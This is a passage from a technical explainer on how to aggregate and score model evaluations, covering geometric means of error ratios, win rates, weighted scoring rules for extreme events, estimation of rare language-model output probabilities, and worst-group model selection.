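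The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 40, the mean is 5.95, the median is 1.0 and the interquartile mean is 1.1. One exceptional score can't dominate the interquartile mean, and it uses more of the results than the median does. But it still doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are, which is a drawback if the designer cares most about the hardest games.

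The choice of summary can greatly change the estimated size of an improvement. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026)

compares an agent called Wayfarer with a version that has no options, using three training runs on each of ten difficult games. Options are skills lasting many steps, which Wayfarer learns and can select as if they were single actions. They multiplied the aggregate score by 2.51 according to the median, 1.44 according to the interquartile mean and 1.21 according to the mean, so the estimated benefit ranged from 21% to 151%.

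In the main comparison, a rival agent, DreamerV3, had a higher mean than Wayfarer, partly because of an exceptional result in one game, Beam Rider. Wayfarer did very badly in a few games, which pulled its mean down to 0.54, below its median of 0.69. A developer choosing between the two would need to decide whether those failures matter more than typical performance.

### Why averages of ratios can contradict each other

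When a developer averages ratios of errors, the choice of baseline can decide which model wins. Suppose models X and Y have these errors on two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's error | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Y's error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X's error divided by Y's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Y's error divided by X's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

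Whichever of X and Y is the baseline, the other looks 25% worse. The two averages disagree because dividing by Y's errors weights the tasks equally, while dividing by X's errors gives task 1 four times the weight of task 2.

If the baseline is a third model, the choice of that model can still determine whether X or Y wins. X has the lower average ratio if the baseline's error on task 2 is more than twice its error on task 1, and Y does if it is less than twice.

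The geometric mean avoids this. For R tasks, it multiplies the R ratios together and takes the R-th root. If Eᵣⱼ is model j's error on task r and Bᵣ is the baseline's, then

Gⱼ = [Π (Eᵣⱼ/Bᵣ)]^(1/R) = [Π Eᵣⱼ]^(1/R) / [Π Bᵣ]^(1/R)

where Π means the product over all the tasks. The denominator on the right is the same for every model. Changing the baseline therefore multiplies every model's result by the same constant and leaves their order unchanged, as long as no error is zero. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace on how to summarise benchmark results.

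This independence has a drawback. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the errors, so halving an error always lowers the geometric mean by the same factor, however small the error was. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.002 to 0.001 in one regime and rises from 100 to 190 in another. Its geometric mean improves, because the product of the errors falls from 0.2 to 0.19. But if a unit of error does the same harm in both regimes, the model has become worse.

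The geometric mean gives a small change in an error E an implicit weight proportional to 1/E. This weight therefore differs between candidates and grows as a candidate improves, which favours further gains where the model is already very accurate. The geometric mean suits a designer who considers a given percentage improvement equally valuable in every regime.

### How fev-bench combines 100 tasks

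fev-bench is a set of 100 forecasting tasks in areas such as energy, retail and health. Shchur and colleagues normalise its results twice. Within a task, they divide each series' absolute error by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made on that series in the past. This forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. They then take the ordinary average over all the series in the task, which gives the mean absolute scaled error. Their main score for probabilistic forecasts uses the same scaling.

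Across tasks, they compare each model with the seasonal naive forecast again and calculate a skill score:

Sⱼ = 1 − exp[(1/R) × Σ log clip(Eᵣⱼ/Bᵣ)]

Clipping sets any ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and any ratio above 100 to 100. Without it, an error of almost zero on one task could outweigh all the other tasks. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean, so a skill score of 0.4 means the geometric mean of a model's errors is 40% below the baseline's. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also combines scaled errors by geometric mean.

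The geometric mean limits how much a single failure affects the score. If a model matches the baseline on 99 tasks and has 100 times the baseline's error on the other, the geometric mean of the error ratios is 1.05. The arithmetic mean would be 1.99.

But with clipping, the models' order also depends on the baseline's errors. Suppose X has errors of 0.001 and 40 on two tasks, and Y has errors of 0.01 and 10. If the baseline's errors are 0.1 and 10, the geometric means are 0.20 for X and 0.32 for Y, so X ranks first. If the baseline's errors are 10 and 10, clipping sets both models' ratios on the first task to 0.01, which removes X's tenfold advantage there. Y then ranks first, with 0.10 against X's 0.20. Ratios this extreme should be rare when the baseline is a reasonable forecast.

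The geometric mean also cannot undo the weights within each task, where the average is arithmetic. A series that followed its seasonal pattern almost perfectly in the past has a tiny divisor and therefore a very large weight. Shchur and colleagues checked that no divisor in fev-bench was close to zero.

### Very strong baselines and very weak candidates

When a baseline is nearly perfect in one regime, that regime's ratio can dominate an arithmetic mean of ratios. Suppose the baseline's errors are 0.1 in regime A and 10 in regime B. Candidate X has errors of 0.5 and 6, and candidate Y has errors of 0.6 and 4. X's ratios are 5 and 0.6, an average of 2.8. Y's are 6 and 0.4, an average of 3.2. X has the lower average because its error in A is slightly smaller, even though Y's error in B is a third lower. The geometric mean reverses the order, at 1.73 for X and 1.55 for Y.

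Some normalisations use the candidates as the reference, which makes the result sensitive to weak candidates. In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied ways of choosing a model for a new image-recognition task without any images from it. They measured regret, the accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. They also wanted to divide regret by the range of the candidates' accuracies, because a loss of five points matters more on a task where all the candidates have similar accuracies.

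One broken candidate can distort that range. Suppose five models have accuracies of 70%, 68%, 66%, 64% and 62%, and a developer picks the one with 64%. The regret is 6 points, or 75% of the range. Adding a model with an accuracy of 10% widens the range from 8 points to 60 and lowers the normalised regret to 10%, although the developer made the same choice. In an average over several tasks, this task would then have less than a seventh of its former weight.

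Kwon and colleagues therefore proposed outlier-robust normalised regret, which works as follows:

1. Find the first and third quartiles of the candidates' accuracies, Q₁ and Q₃.
2. Set a lower fence at Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).
3. Find the lowest accuracy that is not below the fence.
4. Divide the regret by the gap between the best accuracy and that one.

With the broken model in the pool, the quartiles are 62.5% and 67.5%, which puts the fence at 55%. The lowest accuracy above the fence is 62%, so the divisor returns to 8 points and the normalised regret to 75%.

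The method ignores a few very weak candidates when it sets the divisor, but not a large group of them. If more than a quarter of the pool is broken, the first quartile falls among the broken models and the fence usually drops below them. The method also gives very large weights to tasks on which all the candidates are nearly equal, so a difference due to chance can look like a serious mistake. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure still depends on which candidates are in the pool.

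One study tested selection methods on 22 tasks with 43 candidate models. All the methods relied partly on how the candidates had done on other tasks. One gave those tasks equal weight, and another learned to weight them by their similarity to the new task.

| | Average regret (percentage points) | Robust normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.83 | 22.56% |
| Learned weights | 5.36 | 22.70% |
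| Kwon and colleagues' method | 4.66 | 17.81% |

Learned weights did better than equal weights on raw regret but slightly worse on normalised regret. The difference in normalised regret is too small to show which is better, but the method that Kwon and colleagues recommend came first on both measures.

### Win rates and average ranks

A developer can avoid baselines by counting wins. In fev-bench, a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which it has a lower error than a rival, taken over all tasks and all rivals, with ties counting as half. If there are M models,

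win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1)

so the win rate and the average rank always put the models in the same order. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins, also give this order when every model attempts every task.

Gruslys and colleagues favour ranks because they give every game the same weight. In tests that began from positions reached by human players, and with the same amount of training, their agent, Reactor, had a higher median score than a rival called Rainbow (1.65 against 1.53), but Rainbow had the better average rank (4.18 against 4.58).

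Ranking models on each game gives every game equal weight, but it doesn't give every improvement equal weight. A tiny gain moves a model up several places if other models have almost the same score, while a large gain has no effect if it moves the model past no other model. Ranks are therefore most sensitive to differences between models with similar scores, whose order is most likely to be decided by chance.

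They also ignore the size of a failure. The probabilistic results from fev-bench include several disagreements:

| | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% |

FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The gaps are small, but the reversal remained when Shchur and colleagues removed ten tasks whose data some of the models had trained on. AutoETS, a standard statistical method, has a higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast but a much worse skill score, so its errors must sometimes be very large. A model with 100 times the baseline's error on five tasks and the same error as the baseline on the other 95 would have a skill score of about −26%.

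Win rates can also change when someone adds a model. Suppose X beats Y on two tasks out of three, so X has a win rate of 67% and Y has 33%. Two more models are then added, which do worse than both on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third, where Y is first and X is last. X stays at 67% while Y rises to 78% and takes the lead, although neither model has changed. The added models could be two checkpoints from the same training run. The skill score avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed.

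Comparing only two models at a time also keeps other models from affecting the result, but the results may not produce a ranking. X can beat Y, Y can beat Z, and Z can beat X, each on most tasks.

None of this affects which model comes first in fev-bench. Chronos-2 leads on both win rate and skill score, for both probabilistic and single-value forecasts. It also stays first when every subject area, or every group of time intervals between observations, gets equal weight. Second place is less clear. TiRex is ahead of TimesFM-2.5 on both measures for probabilistic forecasts, but for single-value forecasts TiRex has the higher win rate (77.0% against 76.1%) and TimesFM-2.5 has the higher skill score (30.2% against 30.0%).

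## How can predictions of rare events be scored without rewarding false alarms?

A developer who cares most about rare events can score every case and give extra weight to the thresholds that matter, such as those above 50 millimetres of rainfall. Scoring only the cases in which the event happened favours models that always predict it. For very small probabilities, such as the chance that a language model produces a particular harmful output, the developer must also decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and the best estimation method depends on that decision.

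### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting their true belief. Squared error is proper. Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

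The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the first is smallest when p = q.

Absolute error is not a proper score, because forecasting the true probability does not always minimize its expected value. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected absolute error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. When q is 0.1, this is 0.18 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.10 for a forecast of zero. A developer who selected models by absolute error would therefore prefer one that never warned of the event.

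### The forecaster's dilemma

Squared error loses its protection if the developer scores only the cases in which the event happened. For the same event with a probability of 0.1, the average squared errors are:

| | Honest forecast of 0.1 | Constant forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the event | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cases without the event | 0.01 | 1 |
| All cases | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The constant forecast scores perfectly on the event cases but ten times worse than the honest forecast overall. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after the problem this creates for forecasters. People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster, when a forecaster who always predicted calamity looks better than one who gave accurate odds.

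The problem also affects forecasts of a quantity. Lerch and colleagues simulated an outcome with a predictable part (variance 1/3) and noise (variance 2/3). The best forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the best forecast.

| | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
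| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, but most of that is luck. The best forecasts for those cases average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's are about 1.1 too high and so closer on average. The extremist loses this advantage when the outcome is easy to predict, because the best forecast is then close to the truth even in extreme cases.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time scored better over all quarters than a simpler model with fixed ones (0.143 against 0.167, where lower is better). In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model scored better (0.214 against 0.236). Scores restricted to those quarters also made all four models look worse at forecasting the current quarter than a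 quarter much further ahead.

If some candidate models happen to overpredict a rare event, a developer who compares the candidates only on cases where the event occurred will tend to select one that overpredicts.

### Why weighting by the outcome has the same fault

A developer might keep all the cases and give the event cases more weight. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that this also makes a proper score improper. If the weight on outcome y is w(y) and the true probability density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y), so it overstates the probability of the outcomes given more weight.

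For a yes-or-no event, suppose each case with the event counts a times as much as a case without it. The expected squared error is then

a·q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at

p = aq/(aq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and a = 9, the best forecast is 0.5. As a grows, the best forecast approaches 1, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

The exaggeration does harm when people read the forecast as a probability or compare it with a threshold they chose for uninflated probabilities. A developer who knows about it can still safely use the forecast just to make decisions, because acting when the inflated forecast exceeds 0.5 is the same as acting when the uninflated probability exceeds 0.1.

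Developers can safely use weights that depend only on what is known before the outcome. If coastal towns get five times the weight of inland ones, the honest forecast is still best in each town. The same applies to other regimes based on inputs, such as patient groups or context lengths. But reweighting a regime based on the true value, such as all days with more than 50 millimetres of rain, brings back the dilemma whenever that value is hard to predict.

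Selecting cases by what the models forecast can fail too. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency comparing two systems, A and B, on heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 millimetres, B's developers can bring an hour into the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B's developers can't do this, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 millimetres.

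### Putting the weight on thresholds

Gneiting and Ranjan's solution uses a forecast of the whole probability distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

It asks "will the outcome be at most z?" for every threshold z and adds up the squared errors of the answers. The threshold-weighted version is

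twCRPS = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here the weight depends on the threshold, and the same thresholds and weights apply to every case. The honest answer has the best expected score at each threshold, so it also has the best expected weighted total.

Suppose a day brings either no rain or 100 millimetres, and the developer cares only about thresholds above 50. A forecast that gives heavy rain a probability of p scores 50(1 − p)² if it comes and 50p² if the day stays dry. If the true probability of heavy rain is 0.1, forecasting 0.1 every day gives an average score of 4.5, while forecasting heavy rain with certainty every day gives 45. False alarms worsen the average because it still includes the dry days. A forecast that puts all its probability below 50 scores zero on a dry day, however badly it predicts light rain.

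According to *Weighted scoring rules* in the scoringrules documentation, threshold weighting is equivalent to transforming the forecast and the outcome and then using the ordinary CRPS, so the calculation needs no special software. If the weight starts at 50 millimetres, the transformation raises every smaller value to 50.

Threshold weighting also corrected the wrong rankings in Lerch and colleagues' examples. When the score put weight only on the range containing the largest 5% of outcomes, the best forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist forecast 0.575, where lower is better. For high inflation in the current quarter, the more flexible model scored 0.018 and the simpler one 0.026.

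Other scores start from the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. They differ in whether they notice a forecast that gives the extreme region too much probability:

| Score | Proper? | Does it penalise too high a probability for the extreme region? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score multiplied by a weight on the outcome | No | No, it can reward it |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Yes | Yes |
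| Censored likelihood | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional likelihood | Yes | No |

Censored likelihood scores a forecast by its density at the outcome if the outcome falls in the region of interest, and by the total probability it gave to everything outside the region if not. Conditional likelihood depends only on the shape of the forecast within the region, so two forecasts that give heavy rain probabilities of 1% and 50% can get the same score. Conditional likelihood is therefore a poor choice for a developer worried about false alarms.

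Many models output a single number instead of a distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the usual scores to such forecasts, but Taggart later found one. The squared error between a forecast x and an outcome y equals 2∫|y − θ|dθ over the thresholds θ between x and y. A developer can split this integral at 20 millimetres and use only the upper part. If the forecast is 30 and the outcome is 10, the squared error is 400, of which 300 comes from the upper part. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 30, the squared error is still 400, but only 100 comes from the upper part. In an artificial example, Taggart compared two systems with almost the same mean squared error. One was significantly better below a threshold of 10, and the other above it.

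Weather researchers now use these scores. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare how well an AI weather model and a conventional one forecast extreme rain. It also cites a comparison in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by threshold-weighted squared error. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) uses weighted scores to train models as well as to evaluate them.

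Even with threshold weighting, an average CRPS implicitly gives more weight to places with larger extremes, because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome and errors in those places tend to be larger. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) addresses this problem and cites a proof by Bolin and Wallin that the logarithmic score is proper and does not depend on local scale in this way.

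### Do the weighted scores help?

Lerch and colleagues doubted that threshold weighting helps much. They studied tests of whether the difference between two forecasts' average scores is larger than chance would explain. If one of the forecasts is exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the data. This is the same as comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores. Weighting discards some of the evidence, so it cannot make the test more powerful.

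They also found that a very high threshold can favour the wrong forecast. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001 in each case and the developer has 100 cases. There is about a 90% chance that the event never occurs, and a forecast of zero then beats the honest forecast. A proper score guarantees only that the honest forecast scores best on average. In a small sample with no extreme outcomes, a weighted score favours whichever model gave those outcomes less probability. This is the opposite of the forecaster's dilemma, and it could be worse for a developer who wants warnings.

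Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that the point of weighting is to ignore how a forecast does outside the region of interest. They simulated outcomes from a normal distribution and compared two forecasts, one correct only for positive outcomes and the other only for negative ones. Ordinary scores correctly showed no difference, because the two forecasts were equally far from the truth overall. The first forecast did better on scores weighted towards positive outcomes, as someone interested only in those outcomes would want. They also proved that, for such one-region comparisons, censored likelihood gives a more powerful test than other scores that depend only on the forecast within the region.

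Holzmann and Klar's test on Deutsche Bank's share price from 2009 to 2016 gave a similar result. Two models of daily returns showed no significant difference on the ordinary logarithmic score, but one was significantly better when only the larger losses were given weight. They call the other model clearly superior for gains, although its test statistic under censored likelihood, 1.93, falls just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96.

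The two sides are answering different questions. Lerch and colleagues' theoretical argument applies when one candidate is right everywhere, and their further simulations used forecasts that differed only in the region of interest. A developer usually chooses between models that are all wrong somewhere and have different strengths. Weighting then helps if there are enough extreme cases to measure the difference. A more recent working paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, extends the censoring approach to many other scores and proves its advantages in such tests.

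### How often does a language model produce a rare output?

A similar problem arises in AI safety, with much smaller probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about an output that never appears in testing. A model may handle far more inputs in use than in training, so a one-in-a-billion failure may eventually happen. The inputs may also change, particularly if someone is looking for ones that cause the failure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) suggested using estimates of these small probabilities to select models that avoid catastrophic behaviour.

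Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a given token would be its top prediction. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once. The researchers found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion.

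Squared error is still proper at this scale, but the rarest outputs barely affect the average. A tenfold overestimate has a squared error of (9q)², where q is the true probability. That is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ when q is 10⁻⁵ and 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 10⁸ times smaller, when q is 10⁻⁹. Even a 10,000-fold overestimate, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, adds less to the average than a tenfold overestimate of a probability of 10⁻⁵.

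Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss. They write p for the true probability and q for the estimate, while later work swaps the letters. With q for the truth and p for the estimate, as above, the loss is

D = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. A tenfold overestimate gives 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, and a tenfold underestimate gives 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

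The Itakura–Saito loss is also proper, whereas the squared difference of the logarithms is not, even though it too depends only on the ratio. Suppose that, on an estimator's evidence, the probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The overall chance of the output is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and this estimate minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The estimate that minimises the expected squared difference of the logarithms is 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times too low.

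### A loss that stays finite at zero

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and methods that search for examples of a rare output often find none and so estimate zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and source of inputs. They checked each output with a formula fitted to the others. However, the fitting needs true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, and it can correct much of a method's bias before the comparison.

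Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that needs no such correction. For a single output it is

B(q|p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to p

The integral moves from the truth to the estimate. Each step costs more the further it is from the truth, and more again near zero if α is large. The small shift ε keeps the cost finite when p is zero. The average over n outputs is

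L = (1/n) Σ qᵢ^(α−2−γ) B(qᵢ|pᵢ)

For an error of a given ratio, B is almost proportional to q^(2−α), so multiplying by q^(α−2) cancels the effect of scale. The optional setting γ then gives rarer outputs more weight. With γ = 1, an output ten times rarer gets ten times the weight.

The setting α decides how underestimates compare with overestimates. With γ = 0 and a negligible shift, the losses at any scale are:

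| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Squared error's second fault is that, even after correcting for scale, it penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods and between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks.

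The shift also affects the penalty for an estimate of exactly zero. At α = 2, with the shift Parulekar and Liu used, the penalty is about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. If a method often returns zero, its score will therefore depend heavily on ε and on the method's failures with the more common outputs.

### Do the weights keep estimates honest?

Parulekar and Liu's weights depend on the true probability, which might seem to repeat the mistake of weighting by the outcome. They argue that it does not. For a given output, the slope of the loss as the estimate changes is

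q^(α−2−γ) × (p − q)(p + ε)^(−α)

This is negative when p is below q and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at p = q. The weight makes the curve steeper or shallower without moving its lowest point. Each estimate affects only its own term in the average, so the average loss is lowest when every estimate equals the true probability.

The argument covers an estimator that could know each q. An estimator that is uncertain about q has the same problem as a forecaster scored with weights on the outcome, because the weight depends on something it doesn't know. Its best estimate is the average of the possible values of q, each weighted by its probability times q^(α−2−γ). In the example with equal chances of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the best estimate under the neutral setting (α = 1.5, γ = 0) is 10⁻⁷, the same as under the squared difference of logarithms. With α = 2 and γ = 1, it falls to about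 2 × 10⁻⁹. Extra weight on rarity can thus reward an uncertain estimator for understating the risk.

This distortion vanishes when γ = α − 2, because every output then has the same weight. Removing the effect of scale requires γ = 0. Both conditions hold only when α = 2, so the Itakura–Saito loss, with the shift added, is the only member of the family that avoids both the distortion and the effect of scale.

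### The best method depends on the asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and true probabilities to compare three kinds of method, including importance sampling and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that oversampling. QLD splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs, so 65,000 samples yield more than four billion combinations.

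Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. An output with a probability of one in a billion might take nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being passed.

The table gives average losses with γ = 0. For importance sampling, it shows the better of two versions.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
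| α = 1.5: QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| α = 1.5: GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| α = 1.5: importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 380 |
| α = 2: QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| α = 2: GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| α = 2: importance sampling | 83,800 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but QLD has the lower loss when underestimates count for more. QLD tends to estimate too high. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but a few of its estimates are far too low, and the loss at α = 2 penalizes those heavily. At α = 2, QLD was better for all 24 combinations of model and input source, while at α = 1.5 GA-AMLS was better for 20 of them.

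These averages also have implicit weights. At α = 2, the hexadecimal inputs account for about 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss on the two-layer model. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on that model because of the same inputs. Without them, GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52.

The treatment of zeros also changed how the methods ranked. With Wu and Hilton's correction, both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD on the four-layer model, with average losses of 1.48 and 1.92 against 2.16. Without the correction, the importance sampling methods ranked last. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened QLD's results, but the enormous losses for importance sampling came mainly from estimates that fell to zero.

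GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each output. A developer auditing a model for dangerous failures would probably prefer QLD anyway, since its errors are mostly on the cautious side. Someone who has to investigate every alarm might find the extra computation worthwhile.

### The true probabilities must be known

All of these losses compare an estimate with the true probability, so a developer can calculate them only where someone has already measured that probability. Measuring it by ordinary sampling takes many runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ runs. Even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples of an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the value used as the true probability has a typical error of 48%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 100 billion runs.

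The noise is greatest for the rarest outputs, which are also the ones that γ emphasises. When Parulekar and Liu removed the outputs with the fewest examples, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS had its largest advantage on rare outputs, while QLD did better on the two larger models for outputs with a probability above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Developers must therefore choose an estimation method on small models, where they can measure the true probabilities, and hope that the methods rank the same way on large ones. Parulekar and Liu did not test whether they do. Their largest model had four layers, and their rare events were single tokens following random text, whereas a dangerous failure would probably involve a long answer or a series of actions. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues later applied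 a related method to safety tasks on modern large models. It repeatedly shifts computation towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and it gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

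## Does selecting by the worst group work better?

Selecting by the worst group stops a good average from hiding a bad result in one group, but it bases the decision on the score of a single, often small, group. In one simulation, it worked with plenty of data but became unreliable when data were scarce. Averaging the scores of the few worst groups was steadier. When people will use the model under conditions missing from the validation data, a rule that favours consistent performance across the known conditions may be no better than the plain average.

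### Four selection rules

Let Lₖ(h) be candidate h's average validation loss in group k, and let there be K groups. The simplest alternative to the plain average gives every group the same weight and selects the candidate with the lowest

(1/K) × Σ Lₖ(h)

Giving every group equal weight removes the influence of group size. It relies on sensibly drawn groups, because splitting one group in two nearly doubles its weight. Using it also means judging a given error rate to be equally bad in every group, so one person's error counts 1,000 times as much in a group of 20 as in a group of 20,000.

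Importance weighting uses the mix of cases the developer expects in use. If qₖ is group k's expected share, the rule selects the lowest

Σ qₖ Lₖ(h)

This applies the weighting described earlier for covariate shift to groups. Each validation loss gets a weight of qₖ/pₖ, where pₖ is the group's share of the validation set. The rule assumes that the forecast of the mix is right and that cases within each group will stay the same. It counts every future case equally, so better results on a large group can outweigh worse results on a small one.

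In the earlier example of 900 adults and 100 children, candidate X had an error rate of 10% in both groups, and candidate Y had 8% for adults and 25% for children. The plain average favours Y, but if half of the future patients will be children, the weighted error is 10% for X and 16.5% for Y. This weighting makes the children's results count five times as much as in the plain average, which also amplifies the noise in them. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight on case i. Here it is 360, so the weighted average of 1,000 cases is about as precise as an unweighted average of 360.

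Better estimates of the weights cannot make up for missing cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested a method that weights past cases by their relevance and gives no answer when too few are relevant. Under the largest shifts, the method gave no answer for 85% of cases on average. This happened as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, so the study attributed it to the small effective samples.

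Worst-group selection needs no forecast of the mix. It selects the candidate with the lowest

maxₖ Lₖ(h)

A model's average loss cannot exceed its loss on its worst group, whatever the mix of these groups. Selecting by the worst group is a severe value judgement, because no gain in other groups can make up for any loss in the worst one. It puts all the weight on one group, which can differ between candidates.

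The fourth rule takes the best average among candidates that meet a minimum standard in every group:

lowest Σ qₖ Lₖ(h), provided that Lₖ(h) ≤ cₖ for every k

Here cₖ is the highest acceptable loss in group k. Using this rule requires limits that someone can justify. The rule excludes any candidate that exceeds a limit, however low its loss in other groups, but allows trade-offs between groups among the remaining candidates. Sometimes no candidate qualifies, which may be a good reason not to use any of them.

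The four rules can each select a different model. Suppose groups A, B and C will make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the cases the model is used on, and the limit on each group's error rate is 20%. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Candidate | A | B | C | Expected mix | Equal weights | Worst group | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 10 | 30 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 30 | No |
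| Q | 8 | 8 | 18 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 18 | Yes |
| R | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14 | Yes |
| S | 6 | 12 | 20 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 20 | Yes |

Importance weighting selects P, equal weights select Q, the worst-group rule selects R, and choosing the best average within the limits selects S. The worst-group rule can lead to higher error in the other groups. R's error rate is 4 points lower than Q's in the smallest group but 6 points higher in each of the other two.

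The worst-group rule also works badly when one group is hard for every model. If poor images from one hospital give every candidate an error rate of about 30%, small differences in that group will decide the choice, however much the candidates differ elsewhere. Multi-group learning, which Zhang and colleagues study, avoids this by comparing a model's loss in each group with the lowest loss that any allowed model could reach there. A developer could similarly subtract the best candidate's error in each group from every candidate's error, then compare the candidates by their largest remaining error. In the table, that would be 16 points for P, 4 for Q, 10 for R and 6 for S, so the developer would choose Q.

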